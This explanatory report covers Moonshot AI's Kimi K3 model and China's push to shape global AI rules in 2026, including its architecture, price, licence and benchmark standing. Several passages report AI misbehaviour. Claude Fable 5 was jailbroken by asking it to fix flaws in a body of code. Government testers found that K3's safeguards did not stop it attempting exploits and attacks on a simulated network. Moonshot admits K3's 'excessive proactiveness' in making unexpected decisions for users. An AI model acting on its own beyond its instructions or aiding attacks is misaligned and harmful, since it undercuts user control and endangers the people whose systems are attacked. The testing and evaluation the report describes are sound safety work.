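# Kimi K3 and China's bid to set global AI rules at the 2026 World AI Conference

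## Open-weight models and China's AI diplomacy before July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a large language model (a program that writes text and computer code) close in ability to the best American models. The next day China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and asked other countries to agree on a global framework for governing AI. Commentators linked the two events because a government has more influence over the rules for a technology if its companies are good at making it. In *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*, O'Brien (2026) writes that the timing was probably no coincidence.

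Moonshot also planned to release K3 as an open-weight model. By July 2026, Chinese laboratories had been releasing strong open-weight models for a year and a half, and Chinese officials had been courting other governments on AI for even longer.

### Parameters and open weights

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts them little by little to improve the model's output. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, according to Verdict. The largest Chinese models just before K3 had 1.6 trillion, and K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), a Straits Times article based on Reuters reporting. A model's size is only a loose guide to its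 ability, but a better guide to how much hardware is needed to run it.

The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send and receive text through an app or a programming interface, and usually pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Makers of closed models also tend not to disclose how their models are built. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of Anthropic's leading models of June 2026 as undisclosed.

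The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, a list of numbers, as a file. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, train it further on their own data or build it into a product, and the maker cannot monitor what they do or take the file back. Xi and most newspapers call such models "open source". Strictly, an open-source model also comes with the training data and code needed to rebuild it, which laboratories usually keep private.

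Companies give away large models, despite the high cost of training them, partly so that other firms, including American ones, will build products on them. O'Brien notes that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the popular coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5. Free models also earn goodwill among programmers and governments. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, a close reading of Xi's address, the Chinese policy analyst Sheehan (2026) calls open models China's biggest selling point on the world stage.

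A shortage of chips may be another reason to publish a model's weights. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI processors to China, and a laboratory without enough of them will struggle to serve many millions of users from its own data centres. If it publishes the weights, other people's data centres can run the model. This motive is partly guesswork, but the shortage is real. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that China's premier, Li Qiang, named the supply of computing power and chips as a bottleneck in a July 2025 speech.

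Moonshot can publish a model's weights and still earn income from it, because most people who want to use a model with a trillion parameters have nowhere to run it and will pay the company to run it for them. Moonshot sells subscriptions and metered access alongside its free files. But it does give up control over the copies others download. Critics of open release argue that a powerful model in public hands is a danger to safety and security. Their concern has a technical basis, since a company can filter requests, ban an account or switch the model off when it runs the model itself, but not when a copy runs on someone else's machine.

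### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Few people outside the industry had thought much about open-weight models before 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1. The company reported that R1 performed on a par with o1, then OpenAI's leading "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) released the code and model under the MIT licence, which allows unrestricted commercial use, and expressly invited others to distil R1, or train their own models on its outputs. It also released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1.

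DeepSeek also published its method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team took an existing model and trained it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the required format. Training compared each attempt's reward with the group average, then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Although the team showed the model no worked solutions in this first stage, its accuracy on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the team let the model answer repeatedly and took the most common answer. This early version's writing was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese mid-argument, so the team added further rounds of training,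 with examples written in a more human style, to produce R1.

The stock market took a week to react. On Monday 27 January shares in Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI data centres, closed down 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion of market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The previous record was the $279 billion Nvidia had lost the September before, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025). Broadcom, another chipmaker, fell 17%, Oracle 14% and the Nasdaq index 3.1%. Power companies fell too, because investors had bought their shares in the hope of a boom in data centres. McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that Constellation Energy was down 20% by mid-afternoon and Vistra was down by more than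 a quarter.

Investors sold because they feared that good models had become cheap to make and that the industry would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had said that it built its model in two months for less than $6 million, using Nvidia processors of reduced capability. McKenna put this at 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost, but the comparison was shaky. NBC DFW traced the figure to a model that DeepSeek unveiled in late December, before R1 existed, so it cannot have covered the later training that turned that model into R1. On the day of the sell-off, some analysts disputed that the industry would need fewer chips. Those at the investment firm Cantor argued that such advances would increase demand for computing power, and told clients to buy Nvidia.

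Still, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke of a "Sputnik moment", and DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. People also began to talk of a "DeepSeek moment", which has since come to mean any Chinese release that makes people think America has lost its lead.

### China's diplomacy, 2017 to 2025

The Chinese government aimed to lead in AI long before it had a model that foreigners wanted to use. In July 2017 it issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, its first strategy devoted to AI. Thome (2026) summarises the plan's goals in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. China was to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs and make AI integral to its economy by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set a target of 400 billion yuan (about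 $60 billion) for core AI businesses by 2025. Sheehan points out that the figure Xi gave in 2026 was more than double that. The plan already had passages on standards and regulation, though at this stage these were mostly domestic.

The World AI Conference (WAIC) grew out of the same plan. Shanghai's city government held the first one in 2018 with the backing of central ministries, and used it to draw companies and researchers to the city. In a letter to the conference, Xi wrote that AI would raise new problems in law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries should work on them together. For some years the event was largely a showcase with famous guests, such as Alibaba founder Jack Ma and Elon Musk, who debated the future of AI there in 2019.

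According to Sheehan, WAIC was loosely modelled on the World Internet Conference, which China launched in the town of Wuzhen in 2014 to promote the idea that every state may control its own internet. That first attempt at conference diplomacy went badly, and WAIC's hosts have been much smoother. In Wuzhen, the organisers pushed a draft declaration under guests' hotel doors in the middle of the night and told them that anyone who had not objected by morning would count as a signatory. The foreign guests objected vehemently, and the organisers dropped the declaration.

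China's AI policy turned outward in 2023, when Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. It encourages open-source AI, demands that AI stay under human control, and criticizes unnamed countries, widely understood to mean the United States, for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Sheehan says China has consistently told other countries since then that it is the open and cooperative partner and will help them build their own AI abilities. He says this message is aimed mainly at the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which China and many others call the Global South.

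Chinese diplomats adopted their line on open source more than a year before DeepSeek released R1, so they were not responding to the success of a Chinese model. DeepSeek and its rivals later gave foreign governments a reason to listen.

In 2024 China sponsored a United Nations General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI "capacity building", meaning training, equipment and expertise for countries that lack them. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, and China followed with its own capacity-building plan. At WAIC that July, the organisers issued a Shanghai Declaration, whose signatories agreed to goals that few governments would oppose: promoting the development of AI, keeping it safe, building a system for governing it and improving public understanding of it.

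The contrast with Washington sharpened in 2025. At a summit in Paris in February, 58 countries, including China, called for closer coordination on governing AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the American delegation warned against excessive regulation. In July President Trump published a strategy for American dominance in AI that promised to cut red tape. A few days later, on 26 July, Li Qiang opened WAIC in Shanghai. He said that if countries resorted to monopolies and blockades, AI would become "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises". He also said China would promote open-source AI and share its advances, especially with developing countries.

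That conference produced a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which ranged from building AI infrastructure to norms for the use of AI, and a proposal for an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Dawn reported that Li had announced WAICO's establishment, but in 2025 China only called for such a body. WAICO was established a year later, with 29 founding members, at the conference where Xi spoke.

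Most of this diplomacy was still only text by mid-2026, and its practical effect is hard to judge. Sheehan suspects that China will follow through less on capacity building than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of roads, ports and loans abroad, because the economy has slowed and the government has less money to spend, though he allows that he could be wrong. The models were the part of the offer that a ministry or start-up in Nairobi or Jakarta could use immediately, and they came from private companies. By the summer of 2026, it was unclear whether Beijing would keep letting those companies publish their best work.

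### Moonshot AI before K3

Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, co-founded Moonshot in 2023. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology groups. Moonshot's reputation abroad rests on the K2 series of open-weight models, which began in July 2025. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a comparison of many companies' models, lists the later versions in order as a September revision of K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code. K2.5 appeared in January 2026 and K2.6 in April, and the series had ended by June.

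With each version, Moonshot focused more on agents, models that carry out long, multi-step tasks by themselves. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) repeats the company's own figures for K2.6. Moonshot reported that the model worked for 13 hours without interruption, changing more than 4,000 lines of code and rebuilding a complex piece of financial software. It also reported that K2.6 could direct 300 copies working in parallel, and that it matched or beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading American models of the time, on several benchmarks.

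After Moonshot released K2.5, its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million, and by April investors valued the company at $18 billion. By June, Bloomberg reported, it was seeking another $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, ahead of a possible listing in Hong Kong. That valuation was about 300 times the revenue figure from a few months before, so investors were paying for expected growth.

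In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, of running campaigns to distil Claude, its family of models, without permission. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and often legitimate technique, but objected to competitors using it to acquire, in a fraction of the time and cost, what others had spent years developing. The Chinese government called such charges groundless.

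In June 2026, the most discussed Chinese AI company was Z.ai, also called Zhipu, rather than Moonshot. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored near the top American closed models on benchmark tests. Until then, most Western analysts had put the capability gap, the time a Chinese model needs to match an American one, at six months or more. GLM-5.2 cast doubt on that estimate before K3 was released.

### The American models, and the withdrawal of June 2026

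K3 was compared with three American models, two of them from Anthropic. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but at first judged it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. "Mythos-class" has since become a common label for models of that strength.

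On 9 June Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 went to the partners who already had access, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, went to everyone. When a filter detects a request in a risky area such as biology or hacking, it blocks Fable's reply, and in most cases the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A test score for Fable 5 may include some of these Opus answers, which matters for comparisons with K3. Anthropic estimates that at least 95% of sessions never trigger the filter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

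The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, was OpenAI's flagship. It cost less, at $5 and $30. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) claims that the model set a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step work at the command line.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes this best, saying the ban on foreigners was "essentially forcing their withdrawal". Reuters, in its story on the launch of K3, wrote that the US government had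 "abruptly withdrawn" the models a month earlier over security concerns, which is roughly right but omits Anthropic's decision and how the affair ended.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argues that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government's letter gave no details against which to check the company's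 account.

The ban lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organisations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious use, and work with the government on procedures for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that some European lawmakers saw the episode as evidence of an American "kill switch" and another reason for Europe to have its own AI.

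OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and said this should not become standard practice. The public release began on 9 July. Quartz (2026) attributed it to the administration's approval, but a White House official told Axios that no approval was given or needed, because an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing and companies decide when to release their models. By the time Moonshot released K3 a week later, people in most of the world could pay to use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

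## What Moonshot released: Kimi K3, 16 to 27 July 2026

Moonshot released K3 in two steps. On 16 July it began selling access to the model through its website, its apps and a developer API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. For the eleven days in between, K3 was in practice a closed model, so when Xi spoke in Shanghai on 17 July, nobody outside the company and its partners could download it.

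Some reports date the launch to 17 July, Beijing time, but Moonshot's blog index and its announcement on X are both dated 16 July, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) also gives 16 July.

Moonshot AI conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It aimed K3 mainly at long tasks with little supervision, and chose its demonstrations to match. In one, K3 spent 48 hours designing a small chip to run a tiny language model, and the design worked in simulation. In another, it reproduced an astrophysics result in about two hours, which Moonshot estimates would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks. Moonshot also wrote that an early version of K3 had done most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs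 that make AI chips run fast.

Moonshot released the weights on 27 July on Hugging Face, the website where most laboratories publish open models. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot published a detailed technical report the same day, and three of the software tools it used to train the model.

### How the model works

Like other language models, K3 splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, 7,168 in K3's case. The list passes through 93 layers, each of which changes it a little, and the model predicts the next token from the final result. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the word "it" can take its meaning from a noun three pages back. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Moonshot changed both parts, as well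 as how the layers pass along their results.

In ordinary attention, the layer computes three short lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token, then averages the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. This works well, but long texts take a lot of memory and computation. The model has to store every key and value, and the millionth token needs a million comparisons, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

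Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in 69 of its 93 layers, keeps a table of fixed size instead. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, sets out the arithmetic in detail. The simplification behind it is that the weight on each earlier value vᵢ is just the product of the new query q and the key kᵢ, so the output is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens. Since q is the same in every term, it factors out, leaving qᵀS, where S is the sum of kᵢvᵢᵀ. Keys and values in these layers are 128 numbers long, so S is a table of 128 by 128 numbers however long the text becomes. Each layer has 96 such tables in parallel.

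A table that only accumulates soon becomes a blur of overlapping entries, so each new token triggers an update in three steps:

1. The layer fades the table, multiplying each of its 128 rows by a separate rate between 0 and 1. The rates depend on the token, so one row may hold its contents for a whole document while another loses them within a few words.
2. It looks up what the table now returns for the new key and corrects it towards the new value. In symbols, S becomes S + βk(vᵀ − kᵀS), where β sets the strength of the correction. The difference in the brackets is the "delta" of the name.
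3. It multiplies the query into the table to get the output.

A fixed table cannot reliably return one exact detail from far back, such as a single line of a long program, so the other 24 layers (every fourth one, plus the last) use a compressed form of ordinary attention. Together, these layers store 27,648 bytes for every token, by codepointer's count. K3's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is just over a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A full window needs about 29 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 112 if all 93 layers used compressed ordinary attention. The saving cannot exceed a factor of 93/24, a little under four, because the memory used by those 24 layers still grows with the text.

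Attention Residuals change how information passes from layer to layer. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers see only that total, so any one early contribution is hard to pick out. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks of up to 12. Each layer then computes weights that set how much it draws from each earlier block. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this takes about 4% more computing in training and 2% more in use, and brings a small but consistent improvement.

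Most of K3's parameters are in the feed-forward parts, which use a mixture-of-experts design. Every layer but the first has 896 "experts", small networks with their own weights. For each token, a router scores all 896, and only the 16 with the highest scores process the token. Two more experts, called shared experts, process every token. Any division of labour among the experts develops during training rather than being assigned.

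Stable LatentMoE, Moonshot's version of the design, addresses two problems that tend to arise with so many experts. First, the experts sit on many different chips, so the numbers for each token have to travel between chips at every layer. K3 compresses each token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the chosen experts and expands the result afterwards, which halves the traffic. Raschka notes that Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model, already did essentially the same. Second, a few experts can receive most of the tokens early in training, learn the most and so receive even more, while the rest learn nothing. Earlier models corrected this by lowering an overused expert's score by a fixed amount after each step. Moonshot instead uses each batch of text to calculate how much each expert's score would have to change for it to receive its fair share of tokens, and applies that change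 to the next batch.

Moonshot claims that all this, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, meaning that the K2 recipe would need about 2.5 times the computing power to reach the same quality. The company measured this itself, against its own older model, and the figure does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. Despite the efficiency gain, K3 is not cheap to run. *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report in the newsletter ArXivIQ, lists 104.2 billion active parameters per token for K3 and 32.6 billion for K2, so K3 does roughly three times as much arithmetic for every token.

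Moonshot had already tried K3's design at a smaller scale in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters and the same kind of attention, which it published in October 2025. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares the two models and finds that K3 has the same pattern of layers at 58 times the size. The American accusations that Moonshot distilled other companies' models concern K3's training data, not its architecture.

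### Two sums: active parameters and file size

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to the model card that accompanies the weights (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*). This is more than double the 50 billion that would be active if the share of parameters in use matched the share of experts in use, which is 16 of 896, or one fifty-sixth.

The short sum is wrong because not all of the model's parameters belong to the pool of experts. Using the dimensions on the card, each expert has three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the pool holds about 2.72 trillion parameters, and one fifty-sixth of them, or 49 billion, are used for each token. The remaining 55 billion or so, which include the attention parts and the shared experts, are used for every token, bringing the total to about 104 billion per token.

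The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 4.5 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Laboratories have usually stored parameters at 16 bits, which would make the file 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot rounded the experts' weights to a four-bit format in which each small group of weights also shares a scale, bringing the average to 4.25 bits per weight. If the other 55 billion parameters stayed at 16 bits, the total is about 1.56 terabytes. Rounding this coarsely can damage a finished model, so Moonshot applied it during the later stages of training to let the model adapt.

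### Who can run it

All 1.56 terabytes must fit in the fast memory of AI chips, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The best gaming graphics cards have 32 gigabytes, so holding the weights would take about 50 of them. Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes, and a server with eight of them has room for the model and some of its users' text. The model card in Dell's section of Hugging Face lists such a server as compatible. Servers of this class cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

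One server is enough to run K3, but not to run it efficiently for many customers. For that, Moonshot AI recommends systems of 64 or more chips with very fast links between them, because each token's data has to reach experts spread across the chips. Such a system costs millions of dollars, which cloud companies, large corporations, national computing centres and a few universities can afford. A ministry or start-up in a poor country generally cannot, and will rent access to K3 from a provider that can, as it would with an American model. It does gain a choice of providers. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

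Those outside companies also ease Moonshot's shortage of chips. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* said people in Chinese laboratories "talk about it all the time", and expected big hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 once the weights were out.

Moonshot's test notes show some of the hardware it had available. It ran two of the benchmarks on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, although the official version of at least one of them specifies the stronger H100. For the kernel-writing tests, the 16 July version of the launch post (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*) listed Nvidia's H200 and a chip from an unnamed rival. A later version replaced "H200" with "Hopper GPUs", a term for the Nvidia family that includes the H20, H100 and H200.

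### Price

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These prices are well below those of competing American models, but far above what Chinese companies used to charge.

| Model | Launch | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | $0.60 | $2.50 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $3 | $15 |
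| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |

K3 costs five to seven times as much per token as the two older Chinese models. Its output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it costs less than a third as much as Fable 5. In January 2025 investors feared that strong models would become almost free, but K3's price does little to support that fear.

Customers often pay less than the list price for input. A coding agent sends much the same text repeatedly, and Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for text it has recently processed. The company says this lower price applies to more than 90% of input in coding work. At 90%, the average input price falls to $0.57 per million tokens.

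The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as much as on the price of each. K3 always reasons before it answers, by default at the highest of three effort levels, and this reasoning adds to the output. Cost per task is therefore a fairer comparison than price per token, and Moonshot published one for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. According to ArXivIQ's summary, K3 cost $2.03 per task, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly a tenth as much as the Claude models at maximum effort. Moonshot chose the test, and K3 scores especially well on it.

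### The licence

Moonshot has moved in stages away from the permissive MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1. It released K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition, that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". It wrote its own licence for K3, and Lv's description of that licence as a modified MIT licence no longer fits.

The new terms still let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell K3 free of charge, subject to two conditions. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must still display the name. Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot or a partner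 it has certified.

In practice the agreement clause is aimed at cloud companies. A bank could run K3 for its own staff and owe Moonshot nothing. Anysphere, which built a product on K2.5, could build K3 into its coding tool without an agreement, because the clause exempts finished products that contain a model. It would have to display the model's name if its revenue exceeded $20 million a month. A large cloud provider that wanted to rent out K3 directly would have to negotiate with Moonshot. Moonshot can presumably ask for a share of the income, which may be why most of the seven companies Willison found were charging the same prices as Moonshot.

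K3 is therefore an open-weight model with a licence that places conditions on commercial use. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling it "open weight" in its own materials and never claiming the licence is "open source". The Beijing city government, however, did call K3 open source.

The licence requires users to obey the law but sets no other limits on what they may do with the model. It does not specifically prohibit weapons work, surveillance or hacking.

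### What Moonshot published on safety

American laboratories usually release a major model with a long document, often called a system card, on the dangers they tested for. Moonshot's launch post and model card both cover dozens of benchmarks but include no comparable account of dangers. Neither reports whether K3 refuses dangerous requests, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive its users.

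The model card mentions refusals in one footnote, about Moonshot's in-house coding test, which includes some tasks on cybersecurity and safety. Moonshot disclosed how many of the 80 tasks the American models had refused, so that readers could allow for this in the scores, but gave no number for K3. Fable 5 refused one task and passed 13 to a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, and GPT-5.5 refused three.

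In the launch post, Moonshot acknowledges one fault that bears on safety, which it calls "excessive proactiveness". Because the company trained K3 heavily on long and difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advises customers who need K3 to stay within firm limits to include those limits in its instructions.

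The technical report of 27 July included more detail, at least on hacking. According to ArXivIQ's summary, Moonshot's own tests had two tiers. In the first, K3 searched open-source software for weaknesses and found 16 that were previously unknown. It did much worse in the second, which required turning weaknesses into working attacks. When a task required taking control of an operating system's core, K3 failed in 75% of cases. It often gained a foothold but could not complete the attack, kept correcting its code without making progress, or submitted work it had not checked.

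The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested K3 while it was available only through hosted access. They released a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They had little time for testing. A commentator in mtslive's *Moonshot's Red Queen* writes that K3 appeared covertly two days before its official launch, whereas testers had GPT-5.6 for two months before its limited release. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could also run only a selection of their tests, all on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) judged K3 well below the best American models at hacking, but found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network when testers told it to.

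## How far K3 stood behind the American models

Axios made the strongest claim about K3 a day after its launch, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article relied on rankings by Arena, a company that asks people to vote on the work of competing AI models. K3 had ranked first in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see.

Moonshot's launch post put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of K3 overall and listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two among K3's limitations. However, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview from 31 July, the researcher Chris McGuire said that Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable.

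### Moonshot's own results

Moonshot AI published scores for K3 and its main rivals on 20 tests of coding and agent work. K3 came first on six, Fable 5 on 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three. The table shows four of these tests and two knowledge tests from the same post.

| Test | What it measures | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Multi-step work at the command line | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
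| SWE Marathon | Long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (a rating, not a percentage) | Office work, such as presentations and analysis | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard questions from many academic fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

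K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all eight coding tests, but on Humanity's Last Exam it trailed Opus 4.8 by six points and Fable 5 by almost ten. K3 appears to have very thorough training in programming but weaker general knowledge.

The comparison is imperfect because the models were not all tested under the same conditions. A model working as an agent needs a harness, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Moonshot ran K3 mostly in harnesses it chose, often its own, and took many of the rival scores from public leaderboards. The choice of harness made almost no difference on at least one test, the programming test DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in a standard one.

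### Outside rankings

Arena shows people two models' answers to the same request, without the models' names, and asks which is better. For front-end coding, this measures whether a page looks good and works when someone tries it for a few minutes. It is weak evidence of whether a model can find a fault in a large program or carry out a week's research. For Arena's broader text ranking, Axios reported only that K3 had finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

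The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a broader measure, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations in areas including office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on 17 July, which put it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

K3's results within the index were uneven. It came first on a test of automating tasks across business software, and second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private set of long office assignments. On GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess, it was 92 points behind Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that means a judge would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time. K3 answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6 (46% against 33%), but its "hallucination rate", which measures how often it made up an answer when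 it did not know one, rose from 39% to 51%.

Scores on the index are comparable only within one version of it. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave K2.6 a score of 54 in April. In July the company described K3's 57 as a gain of 13 points over K2.6, which puts K2.6 at 44. K2.6's score had fallen because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, so comparing April's 54 with July's 57 would show a gain of only 3 points.

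A third result comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI uses to place models on a single scale even if they were given different tests. *On Kimi K3*, a review in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, cites a preliminary and unofficial score that put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX. The score was also exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. If the score is right, K3 was about as good as one should have expected a Chinese model to be by July 2026.

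So only two American companies were clearly ahead of Moonshot. Several others, with far more computing power, were not.

### Hacking

K3 did much worse at hacking. The joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, UK AISI / CAISI, used two tests.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before it. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the last stage of an attack, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

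"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a model must take over in 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven of theirs. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, badly defended company by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to its network. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

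The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. A customer of Fable 5 would get much less help with an attack. For someone who wants to break into a network, the practical difference between K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the difference in these scores.

Once the weights were released, others could test K3 on their own machines. The security company Irregular did so for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, using tasks that ranged from short technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. K3 did well on the short problems, which included forging certificates and attacking browsers. Irregular found it particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

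### Why the scores may flatter K3

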